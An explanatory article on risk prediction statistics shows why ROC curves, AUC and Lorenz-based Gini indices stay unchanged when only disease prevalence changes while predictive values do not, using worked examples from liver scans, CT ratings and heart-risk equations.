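# Why AUC and ROC curves do not register disease prevalence, and which measures of risk prediction do

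## Prevalence, predicted risk and the ROC curve: the basics

A risk prediction is an estimate of the probability that a person has a disease, or will develop it within a stated period. It can come from a single laboratory test, a radiologist's reading of a scan, or an equation that combines factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors use these predictions to decide, for instance, whether a patient should take aspirin. Health officials can also use them to work out how many defibrillators a housing project needs, an example given in Columbia Public Health's online guide *Risk Prediction*.

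Researchers very often summarize the quality of a risk prediction by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. AUC measures how well the predictions separate people who have the disease from people who do not, and it does not depend on how common the disease is. Anyone who has to act on a prediction does need to know how common the disease is, because a positive result from the same test can mean a 1 in 2 chance of disease in one population and a 1 in 26 chance in another.

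### Risks, thresholds and errors

Prevalence, or base rate (π), is the share of a population that has, or will develop, the disease. In *Diagnostic tests 2*, a statistics note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1994) used data on 344 patients who had a liver scan, of whom 258 had abnormal liver pathology, a prevalence of 75%. The prevalence would be far lower among people visiting a family doctor.

Predicted risk (r) is the probability of disease that a model or test result assigns to a person. To act on it, somebody has to choose a threshold (t), the predicted risk at or above which a person gets treatment or follow-up. For example, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* recommends drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats for adults whose predicted ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (chiefly heart attacks and strokes)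 is 5% or more. For those with a risk between 3% and 5%, it considers the drugs reasonable after doctor and patient have discussed them.

Choosing a threshold means weighing the benefits of treatment against its harms. A low threshold makes sense when treatment does a lot of good to people who would otherwise fall ill and little harm to everyone else. Columbia Public Health gives vaccines as an example. The threshold should be higher when treatment is risky or does not help much.

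A threshold turns a predicted risk into a positive or negative result. People with the disease are then counted as true positives if they test positive and false negatives if they test negative, while people without it are counted as false positives or true negatives. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The liver scan was abnormal in 231 of the 258 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 89.5%, and normal in 54 of the 86 without it, a specificity of 62.8%. Youden's index (J) is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. For the liver scan, J is 0.52.

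Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people whose disease status is already known. A patient with a scan result doesn't yet know their disease status, so they need a predictive value. The positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who do not have it. In the liver data, the positive predictive value was 231 of 263 (88%) and the negative predictive value was 54 of 81 (67%; the published note has 0.59, evidently an error). Altman and Bland then imagined the same scan in a clinic with a prevalence of 25%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the positive predictive value fell to 45% and the negative predictive value rose to 95%.

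Discrimination and calibration describe predicted risks before anyone applies a threshold. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank diseased people above non-diseased people. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies of disease. If predictions are well calibrated, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% will have the disease.

A model that discriminates well can still be poorly calibrated. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) tested several heart-risk equations on 63,845 Chinese men. China-PAR, a Chinese equation, and PREVENT, the American one behind the thresholds above, both had a C-index of 0.685 (the C-index is a version of AUC for studies that follow people over time). But China-PAR overestimated the men's ten-year risk by 17.7%, and PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%. Errors this large matter when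 a recommendation depends on a fixed threshold. If PREVENT's error were the same across the whole range of risk, a man with a predicted risk of 4% would have a real risk above 5%, and would miss a recommendation meant for people at his real risk.

PREVENT did better in the United States. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared it with an older American model, the PCE, in 298,276 patients. The two discriminated about equally well, but the PCE overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's calibration was close to ideal.

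In an artificial example, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, took predicted risks for 5,000 cases and made two altered copies, one with the risks pulled toward 50% and one with them pushed toward 0 and 100%. The ranking of the cases stayed the same, so AUC was 0.825 in all three sets. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too moderate nor too extreme, was 2.08 for the moderate copy, 1.04 for the original and 0.52 for the extreme copy.

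### Drawing a ROC curve

At a single threshold, a prediction has one sensitivity and one specificity. Most predictions can take many values, and each threshold has its own pair. The ROC curve plots all these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and one minus specificity (the false-positive rate) on the horizontal axis.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, published a dataset small enough to work through by hand. A single reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 with abnormal images and 58 with normal ones, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The strictest rule is to call an image abnormal only if its rating is 5. This gives one point on the ROC curve, and lowering the cutoff one rating at a time gives further points.

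| Ratings that count as abnormal | Abnormal images flagged (of 51) | Normal images flagged (of 58) | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 5 | 44 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 3 to 5 | 46 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 to 5 | 48 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 5 (every image) | 51 | 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the reader flags nothing, passes through the points in the table, and ends in the top right corner, where the reader flags everything. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Flagging the images rated 4 as well adds 11 abnormal images and 11 normal ones; flagging those rated 3 too adds only 2 more abnormal images and 6 more normal ones. If the ratings carried no information, the points would lie on the diagonal, because every threshold would flag the same proportion of abnormal images as of normal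 ones. The height of a point above the diagonal is Youden's index at that threshold.

Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives an AUC of 0.893. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-diseased person, with a tie counting as half. In the CT data, pairing every abnormal image with every normal one makes 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 of them, the ratings were equal in 310, and the normal image had the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half gives (2,487 + 155) / 2,958, which is also 0.893.

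Hanley and McNeil stressed that this holds whatever the shape of the two groups' score distributions. They also pointed to its origin in signal-detection experiments, in which an observer has to pick which of two stimuli contains a signal and which is pure noise. The area under the ROC curve is the proportion of correct picks. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024) gives both this interpretation and a second one, that AUC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1.

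### One test in two populations

Suppose a test has two possible results, positive and negative, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. Doctors give it to 10,000 people in population A, where the prevalence is 20%, and to 10,000 in population B, where the prevalence is 1%.

| | Population A (π = 20%) | Population B (π = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people | 2,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 1,600 | 80 |
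| False negatives | 400 | 20 |
| Non-diseased people | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives | 1,600 | 1,980 |
| True negatives | 6,400 | 7,920 |

The ROC curve of a yes/no test has one point besides the two corners that every ROC curve shares. Here that point is at a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.80. To calculate the AUC, we pair a random diseased person with a random non-diseased person. The probability that the diseased person tests positive and the other negative is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The probability that both get the same result is 0.32 (0.16 for both positive, 0.16 for both negative), and ties count half, which adds 0.16. The AUC is therefore 0.80 and Youden's index 0.60 in both A and B.

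Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proved that the AUC of a yes/no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. He is wary of this number because the straight lines on either side of the one real point suggest combinations of sensitivity and specificity that the test does not offer. The AUC also depends on how ties are counted. Without credit for ties, it shrinks to sensitivity times specificity, or 0.64 in this example. On one small data set, two commands in the statistics package Stata gave him AUCs of 0.604 and 0.364 because they treated ties differently. Most software gives ties half credit, which is preferable because a coin toss then has an AUC of 0.50, as it should, rather than 0.25.

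### Bayes' rule in odds form

What does a positive result mean for a person in A, and for a person in B? Before the test, the best available estimate of anyone's risk is the prevalence, which in this role goes by the name of prior probability. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating that estimate once the result is in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so that a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The rule is then:

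posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the proportion of diseased people who get that result divided by the proportion of non-diseased people who get it. For a positive result it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

The rule follows from counting the people who test positive. Those with the disease make up a fraction π × sensitivity of the whole population, and those without it make up a fraction (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the odds of disease after a positive result, which equal the prior odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

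In population A the prior odds are 0.25. A positive result multiplies them by 4, giving odds of 1, or a risk of 50%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.25, giving odds of 0.0625, or a risk of 5.9%. In population B the prior odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. They become 0.0404 after a positive result, a risk of 3.9%, and 0.0025 after a negative result, a risk of 0.25%. The table of counts gives the same answers, since 1,600 of the 3,200 people who test positive in A have the disease, and 80 of the 2,060 in B.

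The test multiplies the odds of disease by the same factors in both places, but the odds in B start so low that a person who tests positive is still probably healthy. The same can be true with a better test. Course notes from the University of York give the example of a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and so a likelihood ratio of 19 for a positive result. At a prevalence of 1%, its positive predictive value is only 16%.

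Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculated how large the likelihood ratio must be for a positive result to be right at least half the time. The answer is (1 − π) / π, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%, about 25 times the likelihood ratio of the test in the example. Pollanen applied this to the scoring tools that American courts consult when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Between 2% and 5% of defendants are typically re-arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial. At 3%, a "high risk" label would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen put the existing tools at roughly 2 to 6. How often a label should be right depends on its consequences, so half the time is a strict standard if the label leads to a cheap second test but a lenient one if it leads to jail.

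Positive predictive value varies even more over a wider range of prevalence. For a test with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, Baygin and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 88.9% at a prevalence of 50% and 0.8% at a prevalence of 0.1%. They also sorted 22 common measures by whether they change when only prevalence changes. Sensitivity, specificity, Youden's index and both likelihood ratios stay the same, while the predictive values and accuracy (the proportion of all results that are correct) change.

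The same pattern appears in tests that give a score rather than a yes/no result. In a companion tutorial, *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed two cohorts with scores in ten bands. The distribution of scores among people with the disease was the same in both cohorts, and so was the distribution among people without it. AUC was 0.934 in each cohort. When the top three bands were counted as positive, 94.4% of positive results were correct in the cohort with 50% prevalence, compared with 47.2% in the cohort with 5% prevalence.

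In the running example, AUC is 0.80 in both populations, even though the risk after a positive result is 50% in one and 3.9% in the other.

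## Why ROC, AUC and Lorenz curves stay the same when prevalence changes

The AUC is 0.80 in both populations because the example assumes that the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in A and B. Statisticians call it label shift when prevalence changes but the distribution of scores within each group, people with the disease and people without it, stays the same. B has far fewer sick people than A, but a sick person is equally likely to test positive in either population.

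Under label shift, the ROC curve cannot change, however rare or common the disease becomes. The label shift assumption can be false for real populations, for instance if cases are milder in one than in another, but it isolates the effect of prevalence.

### The proof

At any cutoff on the score, sensitivity depends only on the distribution of scores among the diseased, and the false-positive rate depends only on the distribution among the non-diseased. Label shift changes prevalence but neither of these distributions, so each cutoff gives the same point on the ROC curve as before. The ROC curve and the area under it therefore stay the same.

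Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, puts the argument into a single function, G. To find G(u), take the score below which a share u of the non-diseased fall, and work out what share of the diseased fall below it too. In the running example, 80% of non-diseased people test negative and so do 20% of diseased people, so G(0.80) = 0.20. The ROC curve and its area are then

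sensitivity = 1 − G(1 − false-positive rate)

AUC = 1 − (area under G)

Prevalence appears in neither formula. It does appear when Sameni writes out precision in the same terms:

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Precision depends on π because it is calculated among everyone who tests positive, and π affects what proportion of them have the disease. Sensitivity is calculated only among people with the disease and the false-positive rate only among people without it, so neither depends on π.

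The same is true of a continuous score. Gasparini and Sacchetto (2020), in *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve*, worked out the case in which scores are exponentially distributed (many low values and a long tail of high ones) in both groups, with a mean m times as high in the diseased group. Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of q is then q^(1/m), and AUC is m/(m + 1). If diseased people score four times as high on average, AUC is 0.80 at any prevalence, the same as for the yes/no test.

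Counting pairs also shows the invariance. If the reader of Hanley and McNeil's CT images had seen ten times as many normal images, with the ratings in the same proportions, the share of abnormal images would have fallen from 47% to 8%. But the numbers of pairs, wins and ties would all have been ten times as large, so the AUC would still have been 0.893.

### Updating everyone's risk to a new prevalence

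A model developed in population A gives risks that are too high for population B, so someone has to adjust them before doctors in B can use them. Under label shift the adjustment is simple. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule compares the two score distributions, which are the same in A and B, so only the prior odds change. Therefore

odds in B = odds in A × [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

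The odds multiplier is the same for everybody. In this example, it is (1/99) / (1/4), or about 0.040, which turns the 50% risk after a positive result in A into the 3.9% risk in B.

Multiplying the odds by a constant below 1 shrinks low risks proportionally more than high ones. If a more detailed model gave someone in A a risk of 90%, the corresponding risk in B would be 27%, a little under a third as much. A risk of 10% in A would become 0.45% in B, less than a twentieth as much. But the update keeps people's risks in the same order, and AUC depends only on that order, so updating the risks does not change it.

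The update does change how many people are above a fixed risk threshold, so a threshold of 30% then corresponds to a different point on the same ROC curve.

### Why researchers value the invariance

Suppose researchers want to evaluate the test in population B. A random sample of 2,000 people would contain about 20 with the disease, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The researchers can run a case-control study, recruiting 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. About 800 of those with the disease and 200 of those without it would test positive. These numbers give a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.80, all correct for B, even though 50% of the participants have the disease, compared with 1% of the population.

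The predictive values from the same study would be badly wrong. Of the 1,000 people who test positive in the study, 800 (80%) have the disease, compared with 3.9% in B. To get usable risks from a case-control study, researchers need to get the prevalence from another source. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for models based on many gene variants in *A multi-locus predictiveness curve and its summary assessment for genetic risk prediction*. They estimate how common each combination of variants is among cases and among controls, take the prevalence from earlier literature or a separate cohort, and combine the three with Bayes' rule. A case-control study alone also can't establish whether a model predicts the right number of cases. Pfeiffer (2024) notes in *Absolute Risk*, a course for statisticians, that checking calibration requires data from a cohort.

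Prevalence does affect how precisely researchers can estimate an AUC. In *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003) tested models that predict insolvency from a company's accounts. On about 200,000 balance sheets, roughly 825 of them from companies that defaulted, one model had an AUC of 0.812. They then drew four portfolios of 500 companies each, with different numbers of defaulters.

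| Defaulters among 500 companies | Default rate | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.838 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.813 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.859 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.872 | 0.062 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. All four AUCs lie within 1.3 standard errors of 0.812, so chance could easily explain the differences between them. But the standard error triples as the default rate falls from 20% to 2%. Studies of rare diseases therefore benefit from recruiting extra cases, which is legitimate because AUC does not change with prevalence.

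Invariance also helps when comparing cohorts. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 in a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease and 0.70 in a clinic where 5% do, the difference in prevalence alone cannot explain the gap. The patients, the measurements or the diagnosis must also differ in some way. The same reasoning applies in finance, where default rates rise and fall with the economy. *Appraising Credit Ratings* (2016), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, used the OECD's country risk ratings to predict which countries would have an IMF program, a sign of financial distress. It compared the ROC curve with the curve bankers use more often, which plots defaulters against all borrowers, and counted the ROC curve's independence from the probability of default as an advantage.

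Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, tested how 18 measures behave when prevalence changes. The data described 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. Li replaced 30 randomly chosen reoffenders with 30 randomly chosen non-reoffenders, and repeated this until 8% of the people were reoffenders. Doing the reverse raised the share to 83%. The resulting 156 data sets were the same size and had almost the same relationships between variables. Li trained five common types of machine-learning model on each data set and compared them with random guessing.

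AUC was nearly constant across the whole range of prevalence, apart from small fluctuations at very low prevalence. It also ranked the models most consistently. When Li ranked by AUC, the variance of a model's rank across the data sets was between 0.11 and 0.42 for the five trained models. The variance was between 0.53 and 0.93 with accuracy, and between 1.26 and 2.21 with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

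Sensitivity fell almost to 0 at the lowest prevalence and rose almost to 1 at the highest, although label shift should not change it. This happened because Li retrained the models at each prevalence and always counted a predicted risk above 50% as positive. When few people reoffend, a retrained model gives few people a risk that high, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. The 50% cutoff therefore corresponded to different points on a ROC curve that hardly changed.

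AUC is stable because it is calculated from sensitivity, which uses only people with the disease, and the false-positive rate, which uses only people without it. Li attributes the stability to AUC's use of every possible threshold, and found that averaging the other measures over more thresholds usually made them steadier too. That explanation is incomplete, because precision averaged over all thresholds still depends on π, which is in the formula at each threshold. Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 10% does not depend on π, even though it uses only one threshold.

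The ranking of the models also calls for some caution. The original data contained only 2,775 reoffenders, but the data set with the highest prevalence had 5,145, so many of those must have been copies. Li split each data set at random into training and testing parts, so copies of the same person could end up in both. That would inflate the measured performance of a model flexible enough to memorize individuals, such as a random forest, and could make its lead over simpler models look more consistent than it is.

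Li argues that a measure should not change merely because prevalence changes, since it would then no longer describe the model itself. This rule suits someone choosing between algorithms or checking whether a model has got worse since last year, but it doesn't suit a doctor in population B, for whom the drop in positive predictive value from 50% to 3.9% is the most important fact about the test. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, object to AUC on similar grounds. Doctors see patients one at a time, each with a prior risk that the prediction will revise, rather than in pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient to tell apart.

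### The Lorenz curve drawn against the non-diseased

Wu and Lee prefer measures based on the Lorenz curve, which economists have used since 1905 to describe inequality. A Lorenz curve for income plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

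A Lorenz curve for a risk prediction ranks people from lowest to highest risk and uses cases of disease in place of income. Its horizontal axis can count either non-diseased people alone or the whole population, and the two versions respond differently to prevalence.

The version with the non-diseased goes back to *Probabilistic analysis of global performances of diagnostic tests* (Lee, 1999), which Wu and Lee credit with bringing the Lorenz curve into biomedicine. Each point on the curve shows the shares of the non-diseased and of the diseased who fall below a given level of risk. For the yes/no test, the people at lower risk are those who test negative. They include 80% of the non-diseased and 20% of the diseased, so the curve runs from the bottom left corner to (0.80, 0.20) and then to the top right corner.

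The ROC curve of the same test passes through (0.20, 0.80). Both coordinates have been subtracted from 1, which rotates the graph by 180 degrees. Gasparini and Sacchetto prove the general rule that if φ is the Lorenz curve, the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of q is 1 − φ(1 − q). This is Sameni's formula with φ in place of G. Because the Lorenz curve is the ROC curve rotated, label shift does not change it either.

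The rule requires people to be in order of their actual risk, but a raw score does not always put them in that order, because very low and very high values can both indicate high risk. When Engelmann and colleagues ranked companies by the change in their ratio of sales to assets, the AUC was 0.586. It rose to 0.613 when they ranked the companies by the likelihood ratio of each value, which puts them in order of risk. The Lorenz curve corresponds to this second ranking.

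Two numbers commonly summarize a Lorenz curve. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. Turning the graph upside down does not alter areas, so this equals twice the area between the ROC curve and its diagonal, or 2 × (AUC − 0.5). Hence

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The Gini index therefore contains the same information as AUC, but on a scale from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

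The Pietra index is the largest vertical distance between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. At any point this distance is specificity minus (1 − sensitivity), which is Youden's index, J, so the Pietra index is the highest J at any threshold. It is also the largest vertical distance between the ROC curve and its diagonal. In the CT data the Pietra index is 0.639, which occurs when the reader counts ratings of 4 and 5 as abnormal. The Gini index is 0.786.

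The yes/no test has only one threshold of interest, and its Gini and Pietra indices are both 0.60. The exponential score with m = 4 has the same AUC and so the same Gini index, but its Pietra index is 0.47. It therefore separates the two groups less well at its best single cutoff than the yes/no test does.

The Pietra index can differ when AUC does not, so it can reveal improvements that barely change AUC. Wu and Lee showed this in a simulation where they added one of two new markers to a model with one score. One marker was equally informative for everyone, while the other was informative mainly for people in the "gray zone", whose predicted risk was close to the prevalence.

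| | AUC | Gini index | Pietra index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.822 | 0.644 | 0.485 |
| With the marker that works for everyone | 0.841 | 0.683 | 0.521 |
| With the gray-zone marker | 0.844 | 0.687 | 0.568 |

The two improved models have almost the same AUC and Gini, but the Pietra index is clearly higher for the model with the gray-zone marker. The Pietra index measures the gap between the ROC curve and the diagonal at its widest, which is where the curve's slope is 1. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the score there, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a person's risk equal to the prevalence. A marker that moves people away from that risk, in the right direction, widens this gap and so raises the Pietra index.

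### The Lorenz curve drawn against the whole population

Health officials planning a screening program usually do not know who is diseased, so they can rank the whole population by risk but not the non-diseased alone. The second Lorenz curve uses this ranking to plot the cumulative share of cases against the cumulative share of the whole population. In finance, the same graph, drawn starting with the riskiest borrower, is called the cumulative accuracy profile. It is the bankers' curve in *Appraising Credit Ratings*.

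Prevalence enters this curve because the population is a mixture of diseased and non-diseased people. At any level of risk, let u be the share of the non-diseased who fall below it, v the share of the diseased who do, and w the share of the whole population. Then w = πv + (1 − π)u. Subtracting v from both sides gives

w − v = (1 − π)(u − v)

The left side is the horizontal distance between the population curve and the diagonal at height v. The right side is the same distance for the curve drawn against the non-diseased, multiplied by 1 − π. Because this holds at every height, the area between the curve and the diagonal is also multiplied by 1 − π. The Gini index of the population curve is therefore (1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1). Engelmann and colleagues get the same result by adding up the area under the curve strip by strip.

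| | Population A (π = 20%) | Population B (π = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population testing negative | 68% | 79.4% |
| Share of cases among them | 20% | 20% |
| Gini index of the population curve | 0.48 | 0.594 |
| Gini index of a perfect test | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First Gini index divided by the second | 0.60 | 0.60 |

So the population Gini index is higher in B, where the disease is rarer and a person who tests positive is much less likely to have it. The index is higher because fewer cases can be concentrated in a smaller share of the population. A perfect test can narrow the cases down to 20% of the population in A and 1% in B. Dividing the index by its value for a perfect test corrects for this difference and gives 2 × AUC − 1 again, which does not depend on prevalence. Bankers call this the accuracy ratio.

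The difference between the two versions is small for rare diseases. At a prevalence of 1%, the Gini index is 0.594 on one curve and 0.60 on the other. Pfeiffer (2004), in *Criteria for Assessment of Performance of Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, therefore links AUC to the Gini index only "for rare events". For common outcomes, it matters which version a paper reports. The insolvency model with an AUC of 0.812 has a population Gini index of 0.62 in the full data, where 0.4% of companies defaulted. In a portfolio with 20% defaulters and the same AUC, the index would be 0.50, and a reader could easily think the model was worse.

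Both Gini indices describe relative differences in risk. Wei and colleagues use an absolute measure, the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen people, and show that it equals 2π(1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1). Their formula linking this average difference to the Lorenz curve lacks a factor of 2. The average difference is 19 percentage points in A and 1.2 in B. Dividing it by 2π gives the population Gini index and removes most of the effect of prevalence.

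### Multiplying every risk by a constant

A different kind of change, multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor, leaves the population curve exactly the same. Its height at any point is the sum of the risks of the people up to that point, divided by the sum of everyone's risks. If every risk doubles, both sums double and the ratio stays the same.

Suppose half the people in a population have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 3%. In a second population every risk is ten times as high, so half the people are at 10% and half at 30%.

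| | Risks of 1% and 3% | Risks of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the lower-risk half | 25% | 25% |
| Gini index of the population curve | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the non-diseased in the lower-risk half | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| AUC | 0.628 | 0.656 |

The lower-risk half has a quarter of the cases in both populations, so the population curves are identical. In the first population, almost nobody falls ill, so the non-diseased are nearly the whole population and split almost evenly between the two halves. In the second, 30% of the higher-risk half fall ill, which leaves noticeably fewer non-diseased people there. The average risk among the non-diseased is then further below that of the cases, so the two groups are easier to tell apart and AUC is higher.

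Multiplying every risk by a constant differs from label shift, which multiplies the odds. If the risks start at 1% and 3%, label shift to a prevalence of 20% would raise them to 11.0% and 27.5%, with 45% of people in the lower-risk group and 55% in the higher-risk one. AUC would stay at 0.628, but the population curve would move. A constant multiple of risk is the more natural assumption when, say, a longer follow-up period raises everyone's chance of a diagnosis by about the same proportion. It cannot hold at high risks, because no risk can exceed 100%. When all the risks are low, odds and risks are nearly equal, so the two kinds of change are nearly the same and both curves barely move.

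### How many cases, and how many people to follow

Pfeiffer and Gail, in *Two Criteria for Evaluating Risk Prediction Models*, derived two numbers from the population curve for planning a screening or prevention program. The proportion of cases followed, PCF(q), is the share of future cases found among the fraction q of the population at highest risk. It measures how effective a program of a given size would be. The proportion needed to follow, PNF(p), is the fraction of the population, starting from the highest risk, that a program must follow to include a share p of future cases. Planners can use it to judge whether a given goal is feasible.

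Both are readings off the Lorenz curve, taken from the high-risk end. If L(w) is the share of cases among the fraction w of the population at lowest risk, then

PCF(q) = 1 − L(1 − q)

PNF(p) = 1 − L⁻¹(1 − p)

where L⁻¹ means reading the curve backward, from a share of cases to a share of people. Not everyone uses the same letters. *Validation of the kidney failure risk equation for end-stage kidney disease*, which applies both criteria to patients in Southeast Asia, swaps p and q.

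In the running example, a program that aims to include 80% of cases has to follow everyone who tests positive, which is 32% of population A and 20.6% of population B. To include 90% of cases, it would also have to follow half of the people who test negative, because the extra cases are scattered among them and the test does not separate them by risk. That would bring the total to 66% of A and 60% of B.

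If the program can afford to follow only 10% of the population, it can choose 1,000 positives at random from every 10,000 people. It would then include 25% of the cases in A and 39% of the cases in B.

Planners who have followed a cohort long enough to know who fell ill can calculate these numbers by counting the cases. Otherwise, they can add up the predicted risks, since the expected number of cases in any group is the sum of its members' risks. Pfeiffer's 2004 slides define sensitivity in this second way, as the share of the total risk that lies above the threshold. The two methods agree if the model is well calibrated. They also agree if every prediction is wrong by the same factor, because the factor cancels. The Chinese heart-risk equation that overestimated men's risk by 17.7% would give the right PCF and PNF if it overestimated by the same percentage at every level of risk, so a planner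 could not discover the error from either number.

For the same reason, neither number measures how many cases there are. Population B looks better for a program on both criteria, because following 10% of the people includes a larger share of the cases, and including 80% of the cases means following fewer people. But in a population of 10,000, following 1,000 people includes about 500 cases in A and 39 in B, and a program that includes 80% of cases reaches 1,600 in A and only 80 in B.

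## When populations differ in more than prevalence

The ROC curve is the same in populations A and B because the example assumes label shift, but real populations often differ in more than prevalence. A hospital's patients differ from a family practice's in age, additional illnesses and stage of disease. Epidemiologists call the mixture of patients in a population its case mix, and a change in case mix can change the ROC curve.

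### Does disease cause the features, or do the features cause disease?

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned machine-learning researchers not to expect a stable ROC curve when the features used for prediction cause the outcome. Their example was a golfer who plays whenever the weather is pleasant and they have no other commitments. Suppose the golfer is busy half the time, and we predict golf on every pleasant day. If half of all days are pleasant, the prediction is wrong on a third of the days without golf. If 80% are pleasant, it is wrong on two-thirds of them. More pleasant days therefore raise both the prevalence of golf and the false-positive rate.

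In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) agreed about cases like this one but pointed out that causation often runs the other way. For example, an infection causes fever, coughing and weakness. More people are infected during an epidemic, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms as before, so label shift is a reasonable assumption.

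*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) applies this distinction to medicine. Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. If heart attacks become more common and nothing else changes, AUC stays the same but the predicted risks become too low. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack in the next ten years from age and diabetes. A larger share of patients have diabetes at a diabetes clinic than at a family practice, so a larger share will have heart attacks, but two people with the same risk factors may well have the same risk in either place. If so, a model that is well calibrated in one place is also well calibrated in the other, but its AUC can differ because the clinic's patients have a different spread of risks.

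Van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of model in three settings. In the diagnostic model, scores followed a bell curve whose mean was one standard deviation higher for diseased people. In the prognostic model, each person had a true risk, and the settings differed in how these risks were distributed. The table gives the AUC that each setting implies.

| | Screening | Family practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
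| Diagnostic model: prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Diagnostic model: AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Prognostic model: mean risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Prognostic model: AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The prognostic model has a lower AUC in the hospital than in the family practice, even though both populations have a mean risk of one in three. The hospital patients' risks are closer together, which makes it harder to tell future cases from everyone else.

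Real models rarely fit either case exactly. A diagnostic model may include age, which can contribute to a disease but is not a symptom of it. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer only because smoking causes both. If smoking becomes more common, the AUC and calibration of a model that uses yellow fingers as a predictor can both change. A prognostic model can also lose its calibration if the populations differ in a cause that the model leaves out. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) assumes label shift in its method for evaluating clinical models, but only for underlying conditions that produce the measured features. The paper argues that outcomes that take time to develop need other methods, such as survival analysis.

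To test the theory on real data, van Amsterdam compared the AUCs from 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models with the AUCs from the models' original studies. The relative change in AUC, measured from 0.5, had a variance about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validation studies were of diagnostic models, and AUCs also vary more when studies are small.

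### How AUC depends on the mean risk

In *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, Stern (2021) compared two populations in which everyone's predicted risk is correct. Risks are spread evenly between 0 and 2% (mean 1%) in one population and between 49% and 51% (mean 50%) in the other. Both ranges are two percentage points wide, but AUC is 0.668 in the low-risk population and 0.507 in the high-risk one.

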